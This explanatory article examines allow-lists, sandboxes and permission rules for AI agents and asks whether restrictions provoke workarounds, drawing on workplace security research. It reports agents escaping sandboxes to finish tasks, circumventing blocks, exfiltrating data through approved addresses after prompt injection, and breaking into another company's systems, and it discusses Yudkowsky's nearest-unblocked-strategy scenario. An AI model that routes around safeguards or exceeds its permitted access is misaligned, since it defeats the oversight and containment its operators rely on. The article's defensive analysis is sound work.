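# Allow-lists for AI agents: what they cost in capability and usefulness, and whether they provoke workarounds

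## What an allow-list for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The tools let it read files, run programs, search the web or send messages. An allow-list specifies the tools, commands, files or network addresses that the agent may use, and the software around the agent blocks everything else. A deny-list blocks what is on it and allows everything else. Network firewalls and managed office computers used both kinds of list long before language models could run commands.

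There is now more to list. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A growing share of these tools take actions.

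### The harness, and one tool call from start to finish

A language model by itself only produces text. It "does not touch your machine directly," as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains. A program called the harness runs the model, passes its tool calls to the tools, which carry out the actions, and returns the results to the model.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model's response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This goes on until a response contains no more tool calls, and a single request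 from a user can set off hundreds of them. (Bolin sometimes uses "agent" for the harness alone. The looser usage is common.)

The developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with a short session. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a one-line report to the user.

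In the first call of that session, the model's output names a tool (the shell, which runs typed commands) and an argument (the command that starts the tests). Before running the command, the harness compares the request with its rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deny, ask and allow rules. Anthropic specifies that the harness checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule for the same command. If an allow rule matches, the command runs and the model gets the test output. If an ask rule matches, a person decides whether to run the command. If a deny rule matches, the command doesn't run, and the model gets a rejection message instead of the test output.

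That message is a denial, which comes from the policy rather than from a technical fault such as a missing file or a server that is down. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, treats denials as an ordinary part of operation, since an agent may be exploring its options or the user may not have granted a permission yet. The system returns an error message describing the denied access so that the agent can respond sensibly, for instance by asking the user for the missing permission. Anthropic reports that after a denial, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Much of the dispute over allow-lists is about agents trying a different approach.

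Surapani and colleagues want permission to be decided each time the agent makes a call, not just once at the start when it receives a broad credential. An agent with a valid database password still shouldn't delete a table for someone who asked for a summary.

### What a list can cover

A list can name four kinds of thing. The examples below are everyday ones.

| The list covers | The agent may | The agent may not |
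| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | search and read a mailbox | send mail |
| Commands | run a project's tests | publish the project's code |
| Files | write in the project's folder | change files anywhere else |
| Network addresses | open the company's documentation site | open any other site |

Most products offer several of these and mix allow-lists with deny-lists. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's rules for network addresses as "allowlist-first". An entry for one exact host admits only that host.

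A setting that sounds like an allow-list may not block unlisted tools by itself. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the "allowed tools" setting lists the tools that run without anyone's approval. A call to an unlisted tool moves on to the next stage of the check, and in the most permissive mode an agent whose list contains only the file-reading tool can still edit files and run commands. To get something close to a strict allow-list, Anthropic tells developers to combine the setting with a mode that automatically denies every request for approval. Even then, a few unlisted calls that never need approval, such as reading files in the working folder, go through. The word "allow-list" in a manual or a paper is therefore ambiguous unless the text also explains what happens to unlisted calls.

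Restrictions also differ in whether the model sees a refusal. When a Claude Code user denies an entire tool, the harness removes it from the model's prompt, and the model works as though the tool did not exist. When the user denies only certain commands within a tool, the tool stays visible and the model gets a denial each time it requests one of those commands. Both settings reduce what the model can do, but only the second gives it a refusal to react to.

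### An instruction, a check and a wall

A company that does not want its coding agent to use the internet can try to prevent this in three ways, some much more reliable than others.

A developer can write an allow-list as an instruction in the prompt. The harness sends the instruction to the model with everything else, and a well-trained model will mostly comply, but nothing stops a forbidden call if it doesn't. Anthropic says that instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but have no effect on what the harness lets through. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule that exists only in a model's training or instructions holds some of the time, and that how often depends on the input and the surrounding context. It gives the hypothetical example of a monitor of this kind that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised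 requests, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

Or it can put a rule in the harness, which then treats the same request the same way every time, however persuasive the model's output is. The refusal comes back as text, as in the test example. But the harness checks a request before anything runs, so it gets little information about what a program does once it has started. For file and network restrictions that must hold regardless, Anthropic points users to the operating system.

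That third method is the sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Network connections pass through a checkpoint on the user's machine, which compares each address with a list of allowed domains that starts out empty. The limits apply to each command and any programs it starts. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, such limits "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing."

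Sandboxes also have limited coverage. Claude Code's is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under the harness's rules. Inside the sandbox, writing and network access follow an allow-list, but reading follows a deny-list, so commands can read most of the machine unless the user blocks specific locations. The University of Vermont warns that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

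In practice, companies combine the three. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a boundary within which Codex can work without interruption, and Codex requests approval when a task needs to go past it. By default, OpenAI leaves network access off when Codex runs on a user's own machine. The harness also describes the boundary to the model in a message at the start of each session, which Bolin says covers file permissions, network access, writable folders and when to ask the user. The message doesn't enforce the boundary, but it can inform the model of the limits before a command hits one. This is useful because a command that hits an operating-system limit may just fail, and the error text can look much like that of an ordinary fault.

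### Three principles from 1975

The computer security paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which matter most to the argument over allow-lists.

Allow-lists follow the principle of *fail-safe defaults*: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and staff may use only in emergencies. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that mistakes are easier to detect under this default. If someone leaves a needed item off an allow-list, the system refuses a legitimate request, somebody notices, and the owner fixes the list, whereas a deny-list that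 omits a dangerous item lets it through, and normal use may never reveal the gap.

The argument depends on somebody noticing the refusal. That was a safe assumption in 1975, because a person was usually waiting for the result. An unattended agent may be refused and finish the job another way, so nobody learns that the list was wrong.

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. It limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to the military rule of "need-to-know". For agents, the hard part is working out what the task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a small task, leaving a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the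 comment box, but reach nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session. That list is easy to write, but only once the user has stated the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different list.

The developer of an ordinary phone app can declare its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent has no fixed program to inspect and no developer who can do the same. Whoever writes its allow-list has only a request in everyday language, which may leave out many details, and so has to guess what the agent will need. A broader list lets the agent do more of the work but gives less protection. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between access and performance that has to be settled anew in the policy each time.

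*Psychological acceptability*, as Saltzer and Schroeder describe it, requires an interface easy enough that users apply the protection routinely and correctly, and rules that match the users' own idea of what needs protecting. Textbooks often put it more strongly and say that a security measure should add as little as possible to the difficulty of the work. With agents, the user is the person who writes the list and answers requests for approval. Answering them can become a formality; Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. It is much less clear whether the principle applies to the agent itself. An agent does not get annoyed with a rule the way an office worker does, but it has a goal and has been refused, and experiments are needed to show whether that is enough to make it work around the rule too.

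### Permitted reroutes and circumventions

A workaround is any other route an agent takes to a goal after its first route is blocked. Some are harmless and others are what the policy is meant to prevent, but the two can look alike in a log.

Suppose an agent needs a software package to finish a program. It tries to download the package from a public site, but the harness blocks the download because the site is not on the allow-list. The agent then installs the same package from the company's own server, which is on the list and holds approved copies of common packages. This is a permitted reroute. The policy allows the result because the software came from a source the company had approved.

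Suppose an agent preparing a report tries to share a customer file with an outside contractor, and the harness refuses. The agent then uses another tool, which the list permits, to share it. This is a circumvention even if each call in the log may comply with the letter of some rule, because the refusal was meant to keep the file from leaving the company.

In both cases the agent is denied, switches to a second tool and finishes the task. Whether this is a circumvention depends on whether the result defeats the purpose of the rule. That is harder to judge than the examples suggest, because a list rarely records its purpose. An address may be missing because it is dangerous or because nobody thought of it. If the company had blocked the public site because it believed this particular package was unsafe, installing the package from the company's server would also have been a circumvention,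 even though the agent would have acted in the same way. Anyone who counts workarounds therefore has to decide what each rule was for, and researchers may decide this differently from one study to the next.

Developers already try to teach agents the difference between finding a safer path and working around a block. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic explains that when an action is blocked, the agent is told to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after a block Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for the go-ahead, though "usually" leaves unclear how often it does neither.

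An allow-list raises two factual questions. The first is how many tasks the agent can no longer finish, and how much extra time and money the others take. AI safety researchers would count these losses as part of the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money given up to have a safer system rather than a less safe one. The second is how the agent responds when the list blocks the direct way to a goal. A capable agent can stop, ask, find another route within the rules, or circumvent them, and the case for strict lists depends heavily on how often it circumvents them.

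## The case for strict allow-lists

Defenders of strict allow-lists want to limit the harm an agent can do through its environment, so that safety doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a refusal. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), by Anthropic, which sells agents, presents this view in detail. It distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage, which engineers call the "blast radius", keeps growing because agents can do more and people give them more access. In April 2026 the company held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too large.

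Proponents of strict allow-lists argue that nobody can write down every harmful action in advance, so a list of prohibitions will have gaps. A well-trained model will usually, but not always, behave well in those gaps. A boundary around the agent limits the damage whatever made it go wrong. They conclude that developers should set the boundary first and rely on the model's good conduct within it.

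### Why a list of prohibitions is not enough

People working in office security accepted the first of these premises long before there were AI agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises US government departments on allow-lists for computer programs, using the older word "whitelist". Antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as bad and permits the rest. According to the guide, attackers increasingly write malicious programs for one particular target, and traditional detection largely misses those. An allow-list blocks such programs without having to recognise them.

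Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". It has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. If Anthropic is right, the gaps in a deny-list matter more as models improve, even when a model is only carrying out its assigned task.

An allow-list takes foresight too, since somebody has to think of every useful action. Defenders answer with Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice a missing permission sooner than a missing prohibition. A missing permission also does less damage, since it only blocks some work, whereas a missing prohibition may result in the loss of the customer database. This answer is strongest where one harmful act would do more harm than a great many blocked tasks, and much weaker for an agent that tidies up draft documents.

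The case for strict allow-lists is much stronger for limits on files and network addresses that the operating system enforces than for lists of command names. Willison (2026), a programmer, calls lists that match the text of commands "inherently unreliable". He was commenting on an attack, since fixed, in which a data company's agent ran hostile code under a command that its list treated as safe. He would rather assume that a command can do anything the program running it can do, and put the limits outside the agent, in a sandbox.

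### Good conduct is a matter of odds

In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, files or messages that an agent reads. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, describes careful isolation as a core tenet of securing agents because they tend to follow such instructions. One attack on a coding assistant called Cline began with a prompt injection and ended with an agent installed on thousands of computers, with full system access and without the owners' consent.

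Models have become good at resisting this. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts, the figure rose to 5 or 6%. At the lower rate, a company whose agents together faced a thousand attempts a day would still expect about one success a day.

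In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The request looked like an ordinary favour between co-workers, and the prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of them was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The company ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude carried it out in 24 of those runs.

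The figure in the exercise was 24 out of 25, compared with a fraction of a percent on the benchmark, because the instructions in the exercise came from the user. Anthropic explains that the model's defences are based on what the user intends, so they detect nothing unusual when the user gives the instructions. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. In its view, only controls in the environment could have prevented the loss, either a network rule that blocked the transfer or a file rule that blocked access to the credentials.

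In this exercise, Claude did what its user asked and the result was a theft, so better obedience would not have helped. Twenty-five runs of one prompt, written by an insider who knew the product, are weak evidence of how often Claude would fall for this kind of trick in general, but this argument for allow-lists doesn't depend on the rate.

### One limit for every cause

Anthropic sorts failures into three kinds by where they start: a user directs the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness; the model does something harmful that nobody asked for; or an outsider attacks the agent through its tools, its files or the network. Training a model against one of these may do little for the others, whereas a boundary works the same way for all three. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, model or outsider can steal it from there.

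This premise is the most attractive in the argument, but it also needs the most qualification, because sandboxes are software and software has flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) passes on a researcher's warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Anthropic's record is more encouraging, since the standard isolation components held up across its products. The failures were in software the company had written itself, including the program that enforced its list of approved network addresses.

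So the claim that "a boundary holds whatever the cause" applies only to well-tested boundaries, and it becomes less safe to rely on as general-purpose models get better at finding flaws. Anthropic recommends containing the agent through its environment first, then steering it through the model. Each defence can compensate for a failure in the other. The network rule may stop a deceived model, and a gap in that rule does no harm until something sends data through it.

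### What each product gives up

Anthropic sells three products that run agents, and each has a different boundary.

| Product | Where code runs | What the code can reach | What the boundary costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | files in the current session | no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | the user's machine | most files for reading, the working folder for writing, no network by default | the user has to judge requests for exceptions |
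| Claude Cowork | a virtual machine on the user's computer | the folders the user shares | a slower start, and company security software cannot see inside |

The chat product, claude.ai, is the most confined. Claude runs code there in an isolated environment that lasts for one session. Anthropic says very little can go wrong in this setup, but acknowledges that Claude can't do very much in it.

A coding agent would be of limited use under those conditions, because the code it is supposed to fix is on the user's machine. Claude Code therefore launched with the ability to read freely, but it had to ask for approval before any write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user is a developer who can tell what a command will do. Within weeks users were tiring of the requests, and the company added the sandbox.

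Anthropic didn't think it reasonable to ask users of Cowork, which is for general office work, to judge shell commands. It concluded that where people can't evaluate exceptions, the boundary should be absolute and always on. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to lift the agent's restrictions. Login credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Users could still share folders as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

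Anthropic argues for containment first, but it loosened the strictest version of Cowork's containment to keep the product working. In that version, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop that runs the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, a change that it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the locally installed connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, partly because some of them have to work with databases on the user's machine. Administrators now decide which connectors to trust.

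Isolation had another drawback that Anthropic hadn't planned for. Many companies run software that monitors every computer for signs of intrusion, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. This matters to the older argument for allow-lists, which depended on somebody noticing when a list was wrong.

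### How a tighter limit can mean more useful work

Restricting an agent could make it more useful by reducing the supervision it needs. People supervise an agent closely because they don't know how much damage a single command might do. Inside a sandbox, most commands can't reach anything important, so nobody has to approve them one at a time. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

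The remaining requests may also get more attention. Users approve nearly all requests, and Anthropic finds that the more requests they see, the less attention they pay to each. For unattended work, the company publishes a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without approvals. Anthropic similarly argues that an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data.

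People also relax their supervision when there is no boundary. Experienced Claude Code users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users do, though they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Anthropic doubts that this habit will scale, because it depends on an attentive, technical user and gets harder as commands grow more complicated and people run several agents at once. On this view, agents without a sandbox would realistically be supervised by people who have mostly stopped reading the requests.

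However, the 84% figure measures interruptions, not how many tasks Claude finished or had to abandon because the network was closed. A sandbox could reduce both prompts and finished work and still produce the same figure. The figure also depends on the starting point, when Claude Code was asking about every write, command and connection, which is about as interruptive as an agent can be. Compared with auto mode, the sandbox would presumably spare people fewer interruptions.

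The evidence supports a limited version of the claim, that a boundary allows an agent more autonomy. Whether that autonomy is worth the lost access depends on the task.

### When data leaves through an approved address

The main objection to strict lists, from the same Anthropic account, is that data can be stolen through an approved address. Cowork's list of approved network addresses has to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company reported that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make Claude send a user's files out through that address. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The network check allowed the traffic because its destination was on the list.

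Anthropic now prefers to think of each entry on its allow-list as a "capability grant" rather than as a filter on destinations, as it did before. This means that approving an address approves every function the agent can reach through it, so the length of a list is a poor guide to how strict it is. Suppose a company allows its file-sharing site so that an agent can read the staff handbook. If the site also lets people share documents publicly, the company has approved that too, probably without anyone thinking about it.

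Sedgewick and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2015. An administrator can allow all programs from a trusted publisher, which keeps the list short but admits products the organisation may not want and old versions with known flaws. Alternatively, the administrator can list a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved file. This admits only one version of the file, so somebody has to add a new fingerprint after each update.

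Defenders of strict allow-lists reply that the entries should be narrower. Anthropic changed its check so that traffic to its own service passes only if it belongs to the user's own session. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It gives the example of a gym's agent with permissions that specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to specify the actor, the action, what the action affects and the conditions that apply. GitLab (2026), which makes software for programmers, cites OpenAI's observation that an agent's reach still depends on the privileges it can get and the systems it can contact. GitLab infers that existing controls still work but that people must write the lists more carefully.

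This is a good reply, but it makes the list harder to check, and part of the appeal of an allow-list is that a person can read it. Anyone can check twenty addresses in a few minutes, but checking what twenty services let an agent do, on whose behalf and under which conditions, takes serious work. It also has to be repeated, because an online tool can change its behaviour after someone has approved it. Narrower entries also require the list's author to know more about the task in advance.

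### Agents that share a service

Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, approaches containment from outside the AI field in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He starts from that year's incidents, mainly the one in which agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

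Green worries about how agents affect one another. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared service, and that these changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal assistants that share email, chat and documents would supply "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is an attack that copies itself from one machine to the next. He notes that researchers have shown models passing on self-copying instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

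If Green is right, isolating each agent separately doesn't isolate the group. Even if an allow-list correctly specifies what one agent may reach, that agent can still write a message that another agent, with different permissions, reads and follows. This is the same problem as the capability grant, except that the unforeseen function is in someone else's agent.

A defender of strict allow-lists can answer that the agents should never have had a shared service. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a security specialist, Keirstead, who asks why OpenAI's test environment had any way out. He would have had the agents request software packages from people or other agents outside, who would then put the packages somewhere the agents could read but not write. He adds that high-security tests routinely use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. This seems right for a laboratory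 testing a dangerous model, but it helps much less with an office assistant, whose job is largely to exchange messages with other people and, increasingly, with their agents.

People also disagree about whether the right response to loss-of-control incidents is containment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning a problem with what models are disposed to do. They look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity.

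### Where official guidance recommends lists

Government advice on allow-listing depends on the type of computer and how it is managed. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend it for high-risk computers, where security matters more than unrestricted use. For ordinary company machines, they tell organisations to weigh the protection against the disruption to their work. They consider it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management.

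According to the guide, allow-lists work best on machines that run the same programs every day, such as a public kiosk that offers only a web browser. The organisation also needs trained staff to maintain the list, because an update can make a familiar program look unknown and stop it from running. The guide advises a trial period in which the software logs programs that aren't on the list but doesn't block them, so that administrators find missing entries before users do. A list that needs more maintenance can still cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents.

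The guide covers programs on a computer and explicitly excludes network lists, so applying it to agents is an analogy. (For agents, Anthropic refers readers to newer guidance led by Australia's cyber security agency, with American and British agencies among its partners.) The analogy is useful mainly for the guide's condition about steady work. An agent that processes the same kind of invoice every day resembles the kiosk, while a general assistant that may get a spreadsheet and then a travel booking resembles the machines for which the guide's support for allow-lists is much weaker.

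Sedgewick and colleagues also tell buyers to check how easily people can get around a product. They warn that if it is easy, some users will do it to run the software they want. They had employees in mind and treated this as ordinary behaviour to plan for.

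## The case that strict lists defeat themselves, and what workplaces show

Critics of strict allow-lists argue that the lists can defeat themselves, because they close one route to a goal but leave the goal in place. Anyone who still wants the result will look for the nearest open route, which may be less safe than the closed one and harder for security staff to see. If this happens often enough, a stricter list makes an organisation less secure.

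To show that a strict list defeats itself, critics need evidence that the workarounds it provokes do more harm than the list prevents. Locking a front door is still worthwhile even if some burglars then try the window. Workplace researchers have documented many workarounds, but they have rarely measured whether these do more harm than the rules prevent.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applies this reasoning to machines in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an undated entry in the encyclopedia Arbital. He imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from its score for any event in which it administers heroin, and it switches to cocaine.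 They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers researching a new one. After broader bans, it plans to build a separate machine that gives out heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After one more patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goals against its will, and then it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

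An AI has a scoring rule, U, under which option X scores highest. The programmers add a penalty, P, meant to cover everything they would regard as a version of X. At first, the best option under the new rule, U + P, is acceptable. Then the AI becomes able to do more, and the best option becomes X′, which differs from X just enough to fall outside P. The penalty doesn't change what made X score well under U, so the options most like X tend to score well too.

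Yudkowsky expects this only when three conditions hold. First, the AI searches for whatever leads to its goal, so if X is blocked, it can find something similar. Second, it acts in a domain with too many possibilities for anyone to check. Programmers could forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses and be certain that no other square is almost the centre, but they can't be certain of having listed every way to drug a person. Third, the programmers can't state exactly what they value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

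A commenter on the entry replied that the problem mainly counts against one kind of design, a system that maximises a stated goal with penalties added to rule out bad solutions. The commenter thought that this design "looks totally doomed" anyway, and that sensible people will therefore build something else. Today's language-model agents do lack an explicit scoring rule to which a programmer could add such penalties. But Yudkowsky's condition covers any search that may come across a similar option when something blocks it. An agent that reads a denial and tries a different tool call is doing such a search, whatever is happening inside the model.

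The entry ends by recommending something like an allow-list, so critics of allow-lists can't simply borrow its argument. The penalties in the story are a deny-list. Yudkowsky would rather have AIs work within conservative categories of approved strategies than use any strategy that isn't forbidden.

The critics' best answer is that a single approved entry can allow a great many actions. If an agent has permission only to look up one customer's order, somebody can check everything it is allowed to do. Permission to run shell commands, or to use every function of a file-sharing site, is much closer to open-ended, which makes that kind of check much harder.

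As a human parallel, Yudkowsky also says that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a close variant that barely complies with the letter of the law. The entry cites no cases, but workplace security researchers have been collecting similar ones since the 1990s.

### Stricter password rules and weaker passwords

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied password rules after a technology company became concerned about the cost of resetting forgotten passwords. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from the company's employees, then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm.

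Frequent password changes are supposed to limit the damage from a stolen password. Employees coped by choosing passwords that were easy to remember or by writing them down. One said that the constant changes led to "very simple choices that are easy to guess". Adams and Sasse concluded that the rule reduced password security overall. Half of the questionnaire respondents reported writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share of respondents who did so may be higher.

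Employees who had got around one procedure also had less regard for the company's security arrangements in general, and became more careless with their passwords. The technology firm required individual passwords partly so that it could record who had done what. One employee cheerfully admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong, which meant that the records of those transactions named the wrong person.

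Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments see evasion as proof that users are careless, so they introduce stricter mechanisms that take more effort, and users evade those too. But strictness was not the only influence on behaviour. At the construction firm, where computer security was poor and the threats were obvious to everyone, employees took exemplary care of their own passwords.

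This is good evidence about how people respond to a burdensome rule, but it relies on employees' self-reports, and the study did not count break-ins. A password rule also differs from an allow-list because it requires effort from everyone at every login, whereas an allow-list that fits the work requires none from the user until it blocks something.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of complying that employees experienced and expected. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold and then increasingly stop. They call this limited willingness the compliance budget, and they want organisations to use it where compliance matters most.

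Sasse's talk slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, explain what uses up the budget. A security task takes physical and mental effort, and it can delay the employee's real work, make it fail or force a restart. The employee weighs this burden against the risks of not complying, such as a penalty or a loss to the company. The perceived burden matters more than the measured time, and the burdens of separate tasks add up.

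Here is an invented example, with minutes standing in for perceived effort. An employee will tolerate 25 minutes of security work a day.

| Control | Minutes a day | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging in and unlocking the screen | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting for the secure remote connection | 9 | 17 |
| Encrypting files before sending them | 5 | 22 |
| Requesting programs that are not on the allow-list | 6 | 28 |

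The employee complies with the first three controls, which take 22 minutes. Then the company adds an allow-list for programs, and the total rises to 28. The computer enforces the allow-list but nothing enforces encryption, so the employee stops encrypting files, which brings the total down to 23. The allow-list works as intended, and anyone who evaluated it on its own would call it a success, even though unencrypted files are now leaving the company.

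Nobody has measured a real employee's threshold this neatly, and 17 interviews can suggest such a limit but not establish its size. Still, Sasse reports large loads, including half an hour a day spent logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some employees used toy dipping birds to keep their screens from locking.

Others gave up the work instead of breaking the rule. Sasse lists employees who stopped answering email from home, did without a company laptop or avoided working with outside organisations. None of this breaks a security policy, so it would not appear in a count of workarounds, but the company loses the work.

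### When ignoring a rule is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice, although security staff often attribute evasion to laziness or ignorance. Suppose that a fraction p of users suffer a harm H each year, and that a piece of advice lowers p by Δp. The average benefit per user is then Δp × H, and if following the advice takes effort worth more than this, the advice does more harm than good.

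If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes more than about one second a day would therefore waste time overall, even if it stopped the attack completely. Herley, who worked at Microsoft, also estimates the cost of checking web addresses for signs of phishing. If every American internet user spent a minute a day on this, it would cost $15.9 billion a year, with time valued at twice the minimum wage. He put annual American phishing losses at $60 million.

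Herley also writes that users have an "effort budget" for security, an idea much like the compliance budget. Once that budget is used up, users can accept new advice only by abandoning old advice. He doesn't think most of the advice is bad, since strong passwords are better than weak ones, but he thinks the people who give it ignore the time users spend following it.

The same formula can favour an allow-list. If H is the loss of a whole customer database, even a small Δp justifies a lot of inconvenience. But the person who puts up with the inconvenience is often not the one who suffers the harm. Herley notes that banks usually refund stolen money, so their customers have little reason to take extra care. An employee whose manager judges them on finished work is in a similar position. A rule can therefore benefit the company while causing the people who have to follow it more inconvenience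 than it saves them, which tempts them to get around it.

### Shadow security

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company, based in Britain and the United States. The company's chief security officer encouraged people to take part and promised not to identify them. The interviewers asked about the company's rules and how they affected people's work, but didn't press anyone to admit to breaking them.

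Fifty-three employees described security measures that blocked their main task, and 43 said they had resorted to other practices in response. Forty-seven found that following the rules slowed their work. Slow IT support and access procedures led 38 to find their own solutions, and 13 described people using colleagues' accounts while they waited. One new team member waited about four months for access, using other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it.

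All 118 of these employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the measures that employees devise themselves when they think they can't follow the official ones. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one to copy files and deleted them afterwards. The researchers give this as an example of a false sense of security, because employees may misjudge the risks they are trying to manage.

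Security staff and senior managers usually don't know about these practices. Eight employees said their reports of security problems seemed to go unnoticed. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a company may take a lack of complaints as proof that its rules work.

This finding weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people notice wrong refusals and get the list corrected. Employees at this company did notice, but many worked around the rule privately, and it stayed as it was.

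The figures don't show how common shadow security is. The participants all worked for one company and volunteered in response to a newsletter, and the figures count how many people mentioned something, not how often it happened. The study also didn't compare teams under strict and loose rules, so it can't show that the company would have been safer with fewer restrictions.

### Workarounds in hospitals

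In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues found that workarounds to computer security were the norm even in healthcare, where mistakes can kill, and that staff often taught them as correct practice. The team interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. Some emergency supply rooms had locked doors with the code written on them, because nobody wanted a forgotten code to keep a clinician from the supplies. One physician, whose dictation system locked after five minutes and took a minute to reopen, estimated that logging in used up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

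One of their cases involved a hospital's formulary, its list of available medicines, which is very like an allow-list. A doctor who couldn't find the right drug on the formulary typed the order into a free-text box, expecting somebody to see it. Nobody else could see what was in the box, and the patient lost half their stomach.

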